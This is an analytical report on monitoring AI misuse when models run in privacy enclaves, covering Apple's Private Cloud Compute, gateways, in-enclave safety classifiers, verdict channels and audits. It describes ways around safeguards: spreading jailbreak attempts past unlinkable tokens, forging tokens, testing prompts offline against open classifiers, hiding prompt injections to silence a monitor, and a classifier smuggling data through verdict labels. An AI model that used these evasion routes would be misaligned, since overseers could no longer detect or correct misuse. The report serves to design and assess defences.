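Even if every node had a classifier and Apple allowed the verdicts to leave the nodes, Apple couldn't distinguish one person who set off the classifier ten times from ten people who each set it off once. Suppose one person sends ten prompts asking for help with the same cyberattack, and the classifier flags all ten. Apple would receive ten verdicts, each with the relay's network address. The ten single-use tokens would all be valid and all different, and the service that signed them would never have received them before. The prompts might also have gone to ten different nodes, none of which retains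 a request after answering it.

Apple therefore couldn't suspend an account at its tenth flag, because with unlinkable tokens there is no account on which to count to ten.

### What Apple can still count

The problem extends beyond Apple. The IETF's *Rate-Limited Tokens* (2024), a draft from the body that sets internet standards, says the basic protocol for issuing single-use tokens can't link one client's repeated requests, and so can't limit them. Apple partly solves this with a long-lived token, which a device reuses whenever it requests more single-use tokens. The token service can then count how many it has issued against each long-lived token, and can refuse a long-lived token altogether.

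Dittmar and colleagues ran into these limits while testing Apple's model. One long-lived token allowed about 1,000 requests a day. A second limit, which they understood less well, disabled a token for one to two months, in one case after only 400 consecutive requests in a day. Such limits make it difficult to resell the service on a large scale, but they are less of an obstacle to someone who needs 300 attempts to get past a filter and can spread them over a week. They also restrict heavy legitimate use, such as summarizing a lot of email, as much as they restrict abuse.

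Apple has said that it may use the long-lived token, which travels with the prompt to the node, against abuse in the future. A node that detected a serious violation could report the token, and the token service could then refuse it. This would let Apple block a device without knowing whose it was. To block a device only after repeated violations, Apple would also need to store a count outside the nodes, because they keep no record of past requests.

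Both groups found that the necessary checks were not yet enforced. Dittmar and colleagues overwrote three parts of the long-lived token with zeros, including its signature, and the node still answered. Zhou and colleagues found the likely reason in Apple's published code, which checks the token but by default continues if the check fails. An abuser could therefore attach a fake long-lived token to each prompt, and blocking that token would achieve nothing.

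Even with the checks switched on, a blocked user might be able to get a new token. Dittmar and colleagues obtained six in a row from one device and account before Apple's identity service stopped them. The tokens also worked on machines Apple hadn't issued them to, so if someone stole a token and misused it, the block could fall on its owner. Apple has since made the tokens harder to copy from a Mac, although Zhou and colleagues don't consider the problem fully solved.

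Any fix that links a person's violations could also link the rest of that person's prompts. Dittmar and colleagues found that each single-use token contains a value that lets anyone who also has the long-lived token match the two. They reported this as a vulnerability because it shows which requests belong together. Apple limits the risk by giving all the pieces only to the node that handles the request. But a system for counting violations would need much the same link. Researchers are working on credentials that would let a service block a user without identifying or tracking them, but Cloudflare describes this work as at an early stage.

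Relays and tokens don't hide the sender perfectly. The security company NCC Group, which Google commissioned to review its system, found that timing attacks could in theory unmask users (Anderson, Bakos Lang and colleagues, 2025, *Private AI Compute in the Cloud*). Auditors of Meta's system found that a malicious server could give each user a different encryption key and then recognize users by their keys. A provider could hardly use such flaws to monitor abuse without breaking its own privacy promise.

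### When narrow tasks become general ones

Weak monitoring matters less when people can't do much harm with a service. On the version of macOS that Dittmar and colleagues tested, PCC summarized text and email, turned text into lists and tables, suggested replies and followed custom editing instructions, but Apple offered no general chat window. Someone looking for help with a weapon gains little from a summary of a document they already have.

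The model was also weaker than the best models available. Dittmar and colleagues tested it on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, between December 2025 and March 2026, and it scored roughly 17 to 23% below Google's Gemini 3 Pro Preview. A model that knows less is usually less useful to criminals, although MMLU measures that usefulness only indirectly.

But Apple's apps, not its servers, restricted users to narrow tasks. Dittmar and colleagues switched off two security features on a Mac, wrote their own chat program and used it to send PCC any questions they liked, including benchmark problems and moral dilemmas, which the model answered. Someone with similar skills and worse intentions could have done the same.

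Nobody needs to go to that trouble any more, now that Apple (2026) has rebuilt Siri around new models that run partly on PCC. The most capable model, AFM 3 Cloud Pro, runs on Nvidia GPUs in Google's data centers and handles complex reasoning and "agentic" work, in which the model uses other software to carry out a task. The document-tracking site ConductAtlas recorded a new contents list for Apple's PCC security guide. The list includes an agent that holds conversations, uses tools and keeps a limited amount of information between requests. Keeping that information could give a classifier more context, if Apple ran one there, but it also makes it possible to spread a harmful task over several harmless-looking steps.

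Apple (2026) also offers outside developers a PCC model that accepts about 32,000 tokens at a time and can reason at three levels of depth. heise online's *Apple releases large cloud model for free to smaller developers* reports that the offer extends to AFM 3 Cloud Pro. Developers must apply, and their apps must have fewer than 2 million downloads. Apple can therefore control which apps get access without reading prompts.

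Apple also sets a daily limit for each user, with a higher limit for paying subscribers, and counts requests using the user's iCloud account. It can enforce these limits without revealing which prompts came from which user, but the count doesn't show what anyone uses the service for.

Apple's *Expanding Private Cloud Compute*, which announced the service's move into Google's data centers in June 2026, says the privacy requirements "remain exactly the same". It describes new hardware checks in some detail but describes no monitoring for abuse. Private Cloud Compute no longer performs only a few simple tasks with a modest model, so the old argument for doing without such monitoring does not apply.

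It is hard to judge from outside whether the new models are capable enough to make this dangerous. In its model announcement, Apple reports that human graders were about 10% more satisfied with AFM 3 Cloud Pro's text answers than with those of its standard cloud model, and that native speakers helped red-team the models. The announcement gives no results on whether the models can help with weapons or cyberattacks. If they can, limits on volume and the models' own refusals seem to offer little protection.

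Services that run open-weight models have a different argument for light monitoring. Anyone can download such a model and run it on a rented machine with no monitoring, so a check at one private service would stop only people who couldn't or wouldn't go elsewhere. Skilled attackers probably would go elsewhere, but many other people would find a ready-made service much easier, and some of these services offer models with the refusals removed. Phala, a company that rents out models in enclaves, lists "uncensored" versions of Google's Gemma and Alibaba's Qwen. The catalog entry for one Qwen version advertises no refusals in 465 tests. If a private service runs a model like that without a classifier, it has no safeguard left that responds to what the user asks.

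### Enclaves that contain only a gateway

Phala also offers Claude Opus 4.8. Its catalog entry, Phala's *Anthropic* (2026), advertises attestation from an Intel enclave but doesn't specify where the model runs. The enclave most likely contains only a gateway, a program that forwards requests to an outside company, because Anthropic doesn't publish Claude's weights. The entry also lacks the "encrypted" label that Phala gives to the open models it runs in its own enclaves.

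A gateway of this kind decrypts the prompt inside the enclave and sends it over an ordinary TLS connection to the company that runs the model, whose servers can read it like any other request. The attestation is genuine but covers only the gateway's code, so it shows that the gateway's operator can't read the prompt but doesn't show what happens to the prompt afterwards.

A gateway affects monitoring in nearly the opposite way to Apple's design. The company running the model receives the text, so it can use its classifiers normally. But if all the requests arrive through the gateway's account, the company may not know who sent them. Ten flags from one abuser would be mixed with flags from the gateway's other customers. The company could ask the gateway to identify the abuser, but a gateway designed for privacy may have kept no record. Suspending the gateway's account would stop the abuser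 but also cut off all its other customers.

| Arrangement | Can the company running the model read the prompt? | Whom does it see as the sender? | Can it count one user's violations? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary AI service | Yes | The account | Yes |
| Gateway in an enclave, model outside | Yes | Possibly only the gateway | Only if the gateway labels each user's requests |
| Model in an enclave for one business, as at Cohere | No | The business | Only if the enclave releases verdicts with a label for each user |
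| Model behind a relay and unlinkable tokens, as at Apple | No | No one it can name | Only if nodes release verdicts and Apple enforces the long-lived token |

A customer who wants to keep prompts from the model's provider has to check that the attestation covers the machine that runs the model. If it covers only a gateway, the customer has to rely on the provider's contract, such as a promise of zero data retention, after the prompt leaves the gateway.

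## Can a safety classifier run inside the enclave?

An enclave hides prompts from the company that operates the machine, but the model inside works on unencrypted text, which a safety classifier in the same enclave can also read. A provider can therefore screen prompts it can't read. The harder problems are deciding what the enclave may report to the provider and keeping the classifier accurate when nobody at the provider can look at what it flagged.

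The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *On TEEs for Privacy-Preserving Monitoring in AI Governance* presents the idea as an alternative to monitoring people's chats. Every request would have to pass through access controls, safety filters and audit logging. In *Improving Safety with Privacy*, a talk at USENIX Security 2026, Sai Deep Tetali, who leads the team that builds OpenAI's privacy infrastructure, argued that enclaves and attestation can support strong guardrails without routine human access to user data. He also named trust boundaries, operational tradeoffs, appeals, incidents and software updates as problems with such systems.

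OpenAI may already be building a safety classifier that runs inside an enclave. On November 25, 2026, the company announced that it was testing Private Inference, which runs its models in attested enclaves, with a small group of business customers (Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI Starts Testing Private Inference*). Two months earlier, *Beyond Training* (2026), a review of ways to govern AI while models are running, had rated such inference "near-term" because the hardware existed and only the products were missing. A companion system, Private Safety Processing, checks for misuse without giving staff access to the text. But OpenAI didn't mention enclaves when it introduced that system in August, and Faisal doesn't report where the check runs in the pilot.

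### From prompt to verdict

difflabai's *confidential-safety*, an open-source project on GitHub, sets out a whole pipeline. With three commits, no releases and no test results, it is a proposal, not a proven system. If the paralegal's firm used it, her request for a summary of the contract would go through these steps:

1. Her software opens a TLS connection that ends inside the enclave, so the provider's other servers carry only ciphertext.
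2. A pattern matcher looks for listed phrases in the prompt, and classifier models score it for risks such as bioterrorism, cyberattacks and CSAM.
3. A gate compares the scores with thresholds in a policy file, then blocks the prompt or passes it to the model.
4. The model writes the summary.
5. The same kinds of checks run on the summary.
6. A second gate releases the summary, blocks it or removes parts of it.
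7. The enclave records the result in a log that stays inside, and sends the provider a verdict with five fields: an identifier, the risk category, the action taken, the policy version and the time.

If any safety component fails, the system blocks the request, so an attacker can't get unscreened answers by crashing the classifier. However, an ordinary bug in the classifier stops the service for everyone.

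The classifier can also run on another machine, which must have its own enclave. The classifier signs each verdict with a key that exists only in that enclave, and the main pipeline checks the signature and the enclave's attestation before it accepts the verdict. To protect the prompt, the pipeline would have to check the attestation before it sends the text.

In difflabai's outline, the classifier checks the answer only after the model has finished writing it. At 50 tokens per second, the paralegal would wait ten seconds before seeing any of a 500-token answer. A classifier that checks the answer as it streams could hold back only the latest 50 tokens, which would cut the wait to about a second. But if it recognized a problem only at token 400, the first 350 would already have reached the user. The outline also has separate checks for the prompt and the answer, and Cunningham and colleagues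 found that attackers could get past pairs of classifiers that worked this way. A better version would read the answer together with the conversation.

For AI agents, difflabai adds a layer that monitors the whole session. It restricts which tools the agent may use and looks for sequences such as scouting a network, listing its machines and then attacking one. It first issues a warning, then adds restrictions, and finally ends the session. Detecting misuse spread over many sessions would require a longer memory.

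The enclave also prepares reports to the authorities when a classifier is more than 99.9% confident. It encrypts each report so that only the recipient, such as the FBI for biological weapons, can read it, and the provider passes it on unread. The 99.9% is the classifier's own estimate. If the classifier is overconfident, the enclave will report innocent people, and nobody at the provider can catch the mistake first.

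### What a second model costs

*ExpGuard* (2026) describes several common open classifiers. WildGuard builds on a model with 7 billion parameters and Llama Guard 3 on one with 8 billion, while ShieldGemma comes in sizes from 2 to 27 billion. A language model performs roughly two arithmetic operations per parameter for each token. Suppose that an 8-billion-parameter classifier guards a 70-billion-parameter model, and that a prompt has 1,000 tokens and its answer 500. The classifier reads the prompt once before the model runs and again together with the answer, so it processes 2,500 tokens to the model's 1,500. The extra computation is

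(8 × 2,500) / (70 × 1,500) ≈ 19%.

If the classifier keeps its intermediate results from the first reading, the figure falls to about 11%. The classifier also takes up about 16 gigabytes of GPU memory, a fifth of an H100's total.

Measured overhead ranges from almost 24% more computation for Anthropic's first published classifiers to less than 1% lost output for the probe on Reflection AI's model, when the probe had its own GPU. Both figures come from ordinary servers, and an enclave would add its own overhead. A probe suits an enclave well because it needs little computation and the activations it reads never have to leave the enclave.

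A provider could also run the classifier in the processor's enclave and leave the GPU to the main model. Whether this is practical depends on the processor. *Attestable Audits* (2025) ran three safety benchmarks inside enclaves on cloud processors and found that inference cost 21.7 times as much as on a GPU and was about 100 times slower. But Chrapek and colleagues found that processors with AMX, Intel's built-in circuits for matrix arithmetic, can be more cost-efficient than confidential H100s. On the slower processors, a classifier could check a sample of requests afterwards but could hardly keep up with a live conversation.

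### What the enclave may report

All of the following rules let the enclave block a harmful answer. They differ in what else the provider can do.

| Output rule | What the provider learns | Can it suspend repeat abusers? | Can it see trends? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Block silently | Nothing, by design | No | No |
| Tell only the user | Nothing, by design | No | No |
| Send a category and severity | The kind of problem in each flagged request | Yes, if it can match verdicts to accounts | Yes |
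| Send a count above a threshold | Which accounts have passed the threshold | Yes, but later | Only roughly |

Silent blocking restores only the real-time filter. Without a count of refusals, the attacker who makes 300 attempts again has a 78% chance of at least one success. The provider might also be able to guess which accounts were being blocked, because a blocked request probably produces a short, quick reply and the provider can see the size and timing of encrypted traffic. The enclave could pad its replies to hide this.

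Telling the user which rule the prompt broke helps someone with a legitimate request rephrase it, but it also shows an attacker what to change. In a business service, the enclave could alert the customer as well. Under Private Safety Processing, customers receive full alerts while OpenAI sees only a category and a severity. This lets the customer deal with an employee who misuses the service, but doesn't help if the customer itself is the abuser.

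If each verdict gives a category and severity, the provider can do most of the monitoring that relies on counts. It can suspend an account at its tenth flag, watch for a sudden rise in cyberattack requests, and compare accounts it already suspects are linked. To do this, it must connect each verdict to an account, but none of the five fields in difflabai's verdict allows that. The provider would have to match the verdict's time with its own connection records or add an account label.

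If the enclave reports an account's flag count only above a threshold, it reveals less about people who set off the classifier once or twice, usually by accident. The enclave has to store the count between requests, and the threshold has to be low enough to identify an abusive account before many attempts get through. If the filter misses 0.5% of attempts, as before, the chance that one succeeds before the account reaches the threshold is about 5% for a threshold of ten flags, 22% for fifty and 39% for a hundred. If the classifier wrongly flags one request in 2,000, a business that sends 20,000 requests a day will collect about ten false flags daily, so the provider needs to count per user or allow for volume. A single request for help with a nerve agent may deserve attention by itself, so the enclave could send severe verdicts immediately and only counts for the rest.

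None of the rules lets anyone at the provider read the text, so the provider still can't do human review, investigate misuse or retrain the classifier on cases it missed.

### Spelling with verdicts

The LessWrong post *private ai clouds are the future of inference* includes abuse monitoring among the things that users of private AI clouds must still trust. One reason is that the classifier's verdict leaves the enclave, and malicious code could use it to send out other information.

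Suppose that verdicts use eight categories and four severities, which makes 8 × 4 = 32 labels. A choice among 32 labels carries at most

log₂ 32 = 5 bits.

Over 1,000 requests, the labels could carry up to 5,000 bits, or 625 bytes. Each label's five bits are enough to encode a letter of the alphabet. A classifier built to leak text could use "fraud, low" for A and "fraud, medium" for B, and over 1,000 requests it could spell out about 170 words of the paralegal's contract. Leaking a 256-bit encryption key would take 52 requests.

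The classifier wouldn't need a memory, because chat programs usually resend the whole conversation with each new message, and an AI agent may send the same document with hundreds of requests. The classifier could use the length of the conversation to work out which letter to send next.

Other fields can hold more than the label. If the code inside the enclave chooses a random 128-bit identifier for each verdict, it can hide 128 bits there, over 25 times as much as in the label. If it can also delay a verdict by up to a second, and the time is accurate to a millisecond, it gains about 10 more bits. A provider could remove the first channel by having a server outside the enclave assign the identifiers, and the second by having the enclave release verdicts on a fixed schedule.

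An honest classifier reveals far less, because almost all of its verdicts are the same. If it flags a proportion *p* of requests and chooses among 32 labels for those, the average information per request is at most

−*p* log₂ *p* − (1 − *p*) log₂(1 − *p*) + 5*p*.

With *p* = 1/2,000, about the share of ordinary requests that Anthropic's newer filter would have refused, this comes to 0.0087 bits per request, or fewer than 9 bits per 1,000 requests. Those bits can still be sensitive. If a law firm's account received a severe CSAM verdict, the provider might infer that the firm has taken on a criminal case involving such material.

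The gap between 9 bits and 5,000 also makes large-scale smuggling easy to detect. To use the full capacity, a malicious classifier would have to flag nearly every request, and a customer with copies of the verdicts would notice. A small, separate program at the enclave's exit could enforce a quota on flags. But an attacker who sets off the classifier 300 times in an hour would use up the quota, and the provider would see only the first few flags. The program should at least report that the quota has run out.

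### Making the channel narrower

All the figures below assume that the verdict contains nothing besides its label and that its timing carries no information.

| What leaves the enclave | Most it can carry per 1,000 requests | Cost in detection |
|---|---|---|
| One of 32 labels per request | 5,000 bits | None |
| "Flagged" or "not flagged" per request | 1,000 bits | Provider can't distinguish fraud from weapons |
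| 32 labels, in a shuffled batch of 1,000 | 197 bits | Provider must wait for the batch |
| Whether an account passed a threshold | 1 bit | Provider misses abusers who stay below it |

Fixed labels matter most when the alternative is free text or a detailed score. A 32-bit confidence score could carry more than six times as much information as one of the 32 labels. Cutting the labels to two removes most of what makes a verdict useful and still leaves 1,000 bits.

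Shuffling the verdicts leaks less information. If the enclave collects 1,000 verdicts and releases them in random order, only the total for each label carries information. There are C(1031, 31) ways to divide 1,000 verdicts among 32 labels, so a batch can carry at most about 197 bits. If each batch comes from one account, the provider can still count that account's flags, but it has to wait for the batch to fill. That might take a day on a quiet account, and an automated attacker can make thousands of attempts in a day. In the meantime, the enclave can keep blocking harmful answers and could pause a session by itself.

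Differential privacy protects single requests in a different way. It adds random noise to a statistic so that any one record has only a limited effect on the probability of each possible result. Google already combines it with enclaves. *Toward Provably Private Insights into AI Use* (Tandon, 2026) describes a system in which language models interpret users' data inside an enclave and only noisy totals come out.

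Suppose that the enclave adds noise from a Laplace distribution with scale 2 to each user's count of flags, and reports anyone whose result exceeds 10. One request can then change the odds of a report by a factor of at most *e*^(1/2), about 1.65. The chance that the noise exceeds a positive amount *t* is ½*e*^(−*t*/2). For a user with no flags at all, the chance of a report is

½*e*^(−10/2) ≈ 0.34%,

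which would mean about 3,400 false reports per million users. Raising the threshold to 20 reduces that to about 23, but then a user with 15 real flags has only a 4% chance of appearing in a report. Every further report on the same user also weakens the protection.

Adding noise to flag counts therefore works poorly for deciding whom to suspend. It works much better for tracking overall trends, because an error of two or three hardly matters in a total of 5,000 flags. Noise also offers little protection against a classifier designed to leak information through its verdicts. The privacy guarantee assumes that each request changes the count by at most one, which would be false if the classifier let one document determine many later verdicts.

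### Fixing mistakes nobody can see

If an ordinary provider's classifier started blocking a hospital's routine requests, an engineer would read a few of them to see what was wrong. If the classifier ran inside an enclave, the provider would see only that it was flagging more requests.

Daily totals of flagged requests can help the provider notice a change in the classifier's behavior. If a service handles a million requests a day and normally flags 500 of them, chance alone moves the total by about 22 from day to day, so a rise to 600 right after an update would stand out. But the total wouldn't show whether the rise came from more attacks or more false alarms. The provider could also run the old and new classifiers side by side in the enclave and release only how often they disagree. This would show how much the update changed the results, but not which version was right.

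Customers can supply some of the missing samples. OpenAI lets them share flagged content if they want to appeal. Most of these samples will be false alarms, sent in by customers whose legitimate work was blocked, because an attacker has no reason to report a request that got through. A provider that relied on these samples might loosen its classifier too much.

To find harmful prompts that the classifier misses, the provider depends on jailbreak bounties, hired attackers and invented test prompts. It can send test prompts through the live service like any other user, to test the exact version that is running. These tests show how the classifier handles the provider's own prompts, but Alfano and colleagues found that harmful passages in real conversations were harder to classify than generated ones.

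Another model can look for errors in place of a person. In *CorrectGuard*, Microsoft researchers Faulkner, Akpinar and Dressman (2026) ran three open guardrails on 13 public data sets and recorded which decisions were right. They then gave GPT-5.4 ten labeled examples from 12 of the sets and asked it to judge a guardrail's decisions on the remaining one, which stood in for unfamiliar customer traffic. They repeated this with each data set held out in turn. They also tested a stricter setup in which even the judge, a small neural network, couldn't read the text and received only a noisy fingerprint of it, made up of 3,072 ones and zeros.

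| Guardrail | Harmless inputs flagged | Harmful inputs missed | Guardrail's decisions right | Judge right, reading text | Judge right, from fingerprint |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Granite Guardian 3.1, 2B | 10% | 59% | 58% | 84% | 59% |
| Qwen3Guard, 8B | 7% | 46% | 68% | 79% | 67% |
| GPT-OSS-Safeguard, 20B | 6% | 49% | 69% | 83% | 72% |

(A judge that always trusted the guardrail would be right exactly as often as the guardrail. The column for judges that read the text shows the best of three versions.)

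These results favor enclaves, where a judge can read the full text without any person seeing it. With only fingerprints, the judge was hardly better than blind trust. A provider could limit the cost by running a large judge on a small sample of requests.

But the judges were weakest on harmless prompts, where a provider would most need them because most real traffic is harmless. Even the versions that improved on Granite Guardian for 11 of the 13 data sets brought no improvement on OpenOrca, the only set made up entirely of harmless prompts. So it is unclear from these results whether a judge could find the false alarms in real traffic. For judges that give probabilities, the stated confidence differed from the actual accuracy by about 20 percentage points on average, even in the best case. Faulkner and colleagues advise against using such a judge to estimate a guardrail's overall accuracy.

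They recommend using it to sort decisions instead. One fine-tuned judge could pick out about 36% of Qwen3Guard's decisions, with only 10% of those wrong, and the rest could go to a stronger classifier. The fingerprint version could pick out fewer than 2% at the same error rate. Inside an enclave, a small classifier could handle the clear cases this way and pass the rest to a larger one, without any text leaving the enclave.

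### Getting an update into an attested system

After a new jailbreak appears, the provider needs to change its classifier quickly. On Anthropic's ordinary system, deployment was already the slowest stage and could take days. An enclave adds work to that stage because a new classifier changes the enclave's fingerprint. The provider has to publish the new fingerprint, get users' software to accept it, start new enclaves and move traffic to them.

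How long this takes depends mainly on who has to approve the new version. If users' software accepts any version the provider has signed and listed publicly, the extra steps could take hours. If an outside auditor must inspect every version first, they could take weeks, and the jailbreak would keep working in the meantime.

difflabai builds the policy file into the software, so even a changed threshold produces a new fingerprint. A faster design would let the running enclave load new rules signed by the provider. Attestation would then identify the program that loads the rules but not the rules themselves, and the provider could quietly add a category that has nothing to do with safety. A compromise would be to let fast updates add jailbreak phrases or adjust thresholds within fixed limits, and to require a new fingerprint for any new category or any change in what leaves the enclave.

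Some classifiers read their rules from a written policy, so the provider can change the rules without retraining the model. OpenAI released two such models, with 20 and 120 billion parameters, for anyone to download. In OpenAI's *Technical report Research Preview of gpt oss safeguard*, from October 2025, they scored 43.6% and 46.3% on a test that counted an answer as right only if it matched the expected labels for every policy at once. The company's internal classifier scored 52.2%. On these figures, a provider that chose an open model so that outsiders could examine it would lose six to nine percentage points of accuracy.

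The provider also has to retire the old classifier, because anyone who knows the jailbreak can keep using it as long as an enclave running that version accepts requests. Shutting the enclave down immediately would interrupt every agent in the middle of a long task, but letting those agents finish would mean screening them with the weaker classifier for hours.

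## How can users check that the monitor looks only for what it claims?

A safety classifier that reads its rules from a written policy is the same program whether the policy describes nerve agents or political opinions. The paralegal's firm might accept that software in an enclave screens its contracts for help with weapons and cyberattacks, but it would also want to know that nobody has configured the same software to look for planned mergers.

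Attestation alone can't show users what the monitor looks for. If they have never seen the code, its fingerprint only shows whether the provider has changed it. Someone has to inspect the classifier to find out what it looks for, and providers hesitate to allow inspection because abusers could inspect it too. Sanchit Vir Gogia, an analyst quoted in CBINEWS's *OpenAI新增AI安全层，在不保留企业数据的前提下检测滥用* (2026), considers the architecture of OpenAI's Private Safety Processing entirely feasible and thinks the hard part is verification.

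### What abusers gain from an open classifier

An attacker who tries 300 prompts on the provider's live filter raises many flags. With a copy of the filter, the attacker can test all 300 on their own computer and send the provider only one that gets past it. The provider sees no flags, so a rule that suspends accounts at the tenth flag has no effect.

An attacker testing prompts at home can find out whether they pass the filter, but not how the provider's model will answer them or whether a classifier will then block the answers. A probe is even harder to test against, because it reads the activations of a model whose weights the attacker doesn't have.

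Users can't tell which topics an open classifier flags by reading its weights, which are billions of numbers. A classifier that follows a written policy is easier to check, because people can read the policy. But its training could have taught it to flag something the policy doesn't mention, such as a particular name.

OpenAI has released the classifier gpt-oss-safeguard, which ROOST's *A new milestone for open source safety infrastructure and transparency* (2025) presents as a core component of OpenAI's safety stack, but the company keeps its more accurate internal classifier secret.

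A provider can also publish some parts of a monitor and keep others secret:

| Part of the monitor | What users learn if it is public | What abusers gain |
|---|---|---|
| Program that handles text and verdicts | Where the text goes and what can leave the enclave | Little |
| List of categories | The official scope | Little |
| Detailed policy | Where the provider draws the line | Hints on how to word a request |
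| Classifier's weights and thresholds | How it treats any prompt they care to test | Unlimited practice without flags |

There is little reason to keep the program and the categories secret. The real conflict is over the detailed policy and the weights.

An open classifier also allows a check that doesn't depend on the enclave. *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification* (Cankaya, 2026) proposes that, under treaties on AI computing, each side repeat declared computations on hardware it trusts and the two sides compare results. A customer that receives copies of the enclave's verdicts on its prompts could likewise run the public classifier on those prompts and compare. If the enclave flagged a contract that the public classifier passes, the customer would know that something was wrong.

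### A plan that both sides sign

Penchas, Rinberg and a co-author (2026), in *Enabling Verifiably-Scoped Monitoring through Large Language Models and Trusted Compute*, choose an open classifier and let the customer decide jointly with the provider what it may look for. Rinberg's *Auditor-in-a-Box* describes the steps in more detail:

1. The provider and the customer write a plan and both sign it. The plan lists the inputs, the outputs and every step between them. Each step is either a short program, which both sign word for word, or an instruction to a named open model.
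2. The enclave generates a pair of keys and publishes the public one with its attestation. Only the same program on the same chip can recover the private key.
3. The provider encrypts each conversation with the public key and stores the result, which it can't decrypt.
4. When the provider wants to look for something, it sends the enclave the plan, the encrypted conversations and a question. A model in the enclave compares the question with the plan and rejects it if it is out of scope.
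5. The enclave decrypts the conversations and runs the approved question on them.
6. An output filter looks for personal data and for results that cover fewer than three people or items, and releases only what the plan allows.

In Rinberg's demonstration, a user uploads her chats and signs a plan that allows the AI company to ask only what share of them concerns work. The company receives only the totals. To ask anything outside the plan, it would need her to sign a new one.

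This is much stronger than a contract, but a language model decides in step 4 whether a question is in scope, so the provider can run the same open model on its own machines and reword a forbidden question until it passes. A question about "threats to public order" might pass as a safety question but in practice pick out people planning a protest. The plan could fix the exact wording of every question, but then the provider would need new signatures from all its customers whenever it wanted to look for a new kind of jailbreak.

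Rinberg recommends limiting the output to a single bit where possible. Ordinary code can enforce such a limit, so it holds even if the model misbehaves. But it applies to each run, and 20 yes-or-no answers can distinguish

2^20 ≈ 1,000,000

possibilities. The plan therefore has to limit the number of questions as well.

Customers can also test attacks on the open model. They might find a prompt injection, which is text that makes the model ignore its instructions, and hide it in their conversations so that the monitor reports nothing. Rinberg suggests letting the enclave choose at random among several models. An injection that works on two out of five models would then succeed 40% of the time, although an attacker can test all five on their own computers. Rinberg also suggests that each side add a secret filter to catch injections. The filter could read the text but send out only a few bits.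 This would put secret code back into a small part of the system.

The larger gap is in step 3, where the provider's own servers encrypt the conversations. Those servers hold the readable text before encrypting it, so a second, undeclared monitor could read it there. Rinberg distinguishes proof that the agreed monitoring happens from proof that no other monitoring does, and a signed plan provides only the first. If the AI model also ran in an enclave, and that enclave encrypted the conversations, the provider's ordinary servers would never hold the readable text.

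Consumers also probably couldn't negotiate. A bank's lawyers can argue over a plan, but someone paying $20 a month would get a standard one and click "accept". The system is still a prototype. Anyone can sign in to the demonstration as both parties and see each side's data, and no attacker has seriously tried to break the system.

### Proof that a check ran

Users may also worry that a service skips the safety checks it advertises. *Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It* (Jin, Duan and colleagues, 2026) addresses this for AI agents that outside developers run, such as a bot on the messaging app Telegram. The developer wants to keep the agent secret, and users want to know that a guardrail checked its answers.

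An open-source program *f* contains the guardrail *g* and controls everything that goes into and out of the developer's agent *A*, which is kept secret.

1. The enclave loads *f*, and the hardware records its fingerprint, *m*.
2. The program *f* loads *A*, which is not part of the fingerprint.
3. A user sends a request *x*. The agent works on it under the guardrail's supervision, and *f* produces an answer *r*.
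4. The program computes *d* = Hash(*x*, *r*), and the enclave platform signs a document containing *m* and *d*.
5. The user's software checks the signature, computes the fingerprint of the published *f* to compare it with *m*, and hashes its own copies of *x* and *r* to compare the result with *d*.

Removing the guardrail changes *m*, and if the developer edits the answer afterwards, *d* no longer matches. Jin and colleagues tried both and also altered the signed document. The checks caught all 210 attempts.

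On Amazon's Nitro enclaves, the agent and the guardrails took 25–38% longer to respond than on an ordinary machine. Producing the signed document added about a tenth of a second, and checking it took five milliseconds. Renting the machine cost 18.5 times as much ($0.192 per hour instead of about $0.01), mainly because the enclave has to keep the whole guardrail system in memory.

Jin and colleagues warn developers not to advertise this as proof of safety. In their tests, the open guardrail Llama Guard 3 caught only 54% of unsafe messages, and 41% of the messages it flagged were harmless. A dishonest developer can also test the agent against the public guardrail and adjust it until its bad answers pass. And if *f* has a security hole, the agent could run commands inside the enclave and bypass the guardrail. Jin and colleagues suggest accepting only agents that contain only instructions and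 no code.

The system also doesn't hide anything from the developer, who may see both the requests and the answers. In the experiments, the agent's model and Llama Guard ran on outside companies' servers, so the attestation covered only the program that called them, as with the gateways described earlier.

The main limitation for the paralegal's firm is that the proof shows that *g* ran but doesn't show whether anything else ran too. A secret agent could contain a second classifier that looks for mergers. To rule that out, *f* would have to stop the agent from sending anything except to the user, and the developer would need to have no other access to the text.

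### Public logs of code versions

A provider could run the classifier it claims to run for nearly everyone and a different one for a single journalist. A public log makes this harder. The provider enters the fingerprint of every version in a list that anyone can read, and users' software won't send prompts to an enclave whose fingerprint isn't on the list. To target the journalist, the provider would have to list the special version too. Apple's devices already make this check with Private Cloud Compute.

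To prevent unnoticed deletions, such logs usually arrange their entries in a Merkle tree. The log hashes each entry, then hashes the results in pairs, and repeats this until a single hash, the root, remains. Changing or deleting any old entry changes the root. Proving that a list of a million entries contains a particular one takes only about 20 hashes. The operator could still show different lists to different people, so users or independent observers need to compare the roots they receive.

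A log of fingerprints shows that something has changed, but not what. Users can find out what changed when the source code is public and they can compile it to the same fingerprint. Few programs allow this today, according to MIRI's essay on enclaves. A common substitute is to have a service such as GitHub Actions build the program and sign a statement of what it built, but users then have to trust that service.

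The fingerprint may also omit something important. According to the essay, Trail of Bits' audit of the WhatsApp system heavily emphasized such gaps, which can include settings that switch features on and off. Rules that the enclave loads while running, to speed up updates, would also be missing from the log.

### Auditors for a secret classifier

If the policy has to stay secret, the provider can publish its hash. *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (Bicakci, 2026) describes a similar arrangement for public agencies that use AI to score grant applications. The agency keeps its scoring rules secret because applicants could tailor their applications to them. But it records hashes of the approved model, rules and instructions in a public log, and an independent auditor checks that the enclave used exactly those.

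For a safety classifier, an auditor would read the secret policy, confirm that it covers only the announced categories, and sign its hash. The customer's software would accept only enclaves that use the signed policy. The provider should add a random number to the policy before hashing it, because otherwise people could test guesses at its wording against the hash. Bicakci warns of a conflict of interest if the agency also maintains the list of approved versions, and would prefer that a regulator or another independent body keep it.

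The auditor also has to test the classifier, because it might not follow its policy. Suppose that the auditor sends it 3,000 varied prompts about politics, religion and business, and it flags none of them. If it flagged one such prompt in 1,000, the chance of this result would be

0.999^3000 ≈ 5%.

The auditor can therefore be fairly confident that the true rate is lower. Testing like this is good at finding a scope that is too broad, but it often misses a narrow, deliberate target. For example, a classifier that reacts only to one dissident's name would pass the same test unless the auditor happened to include that name.

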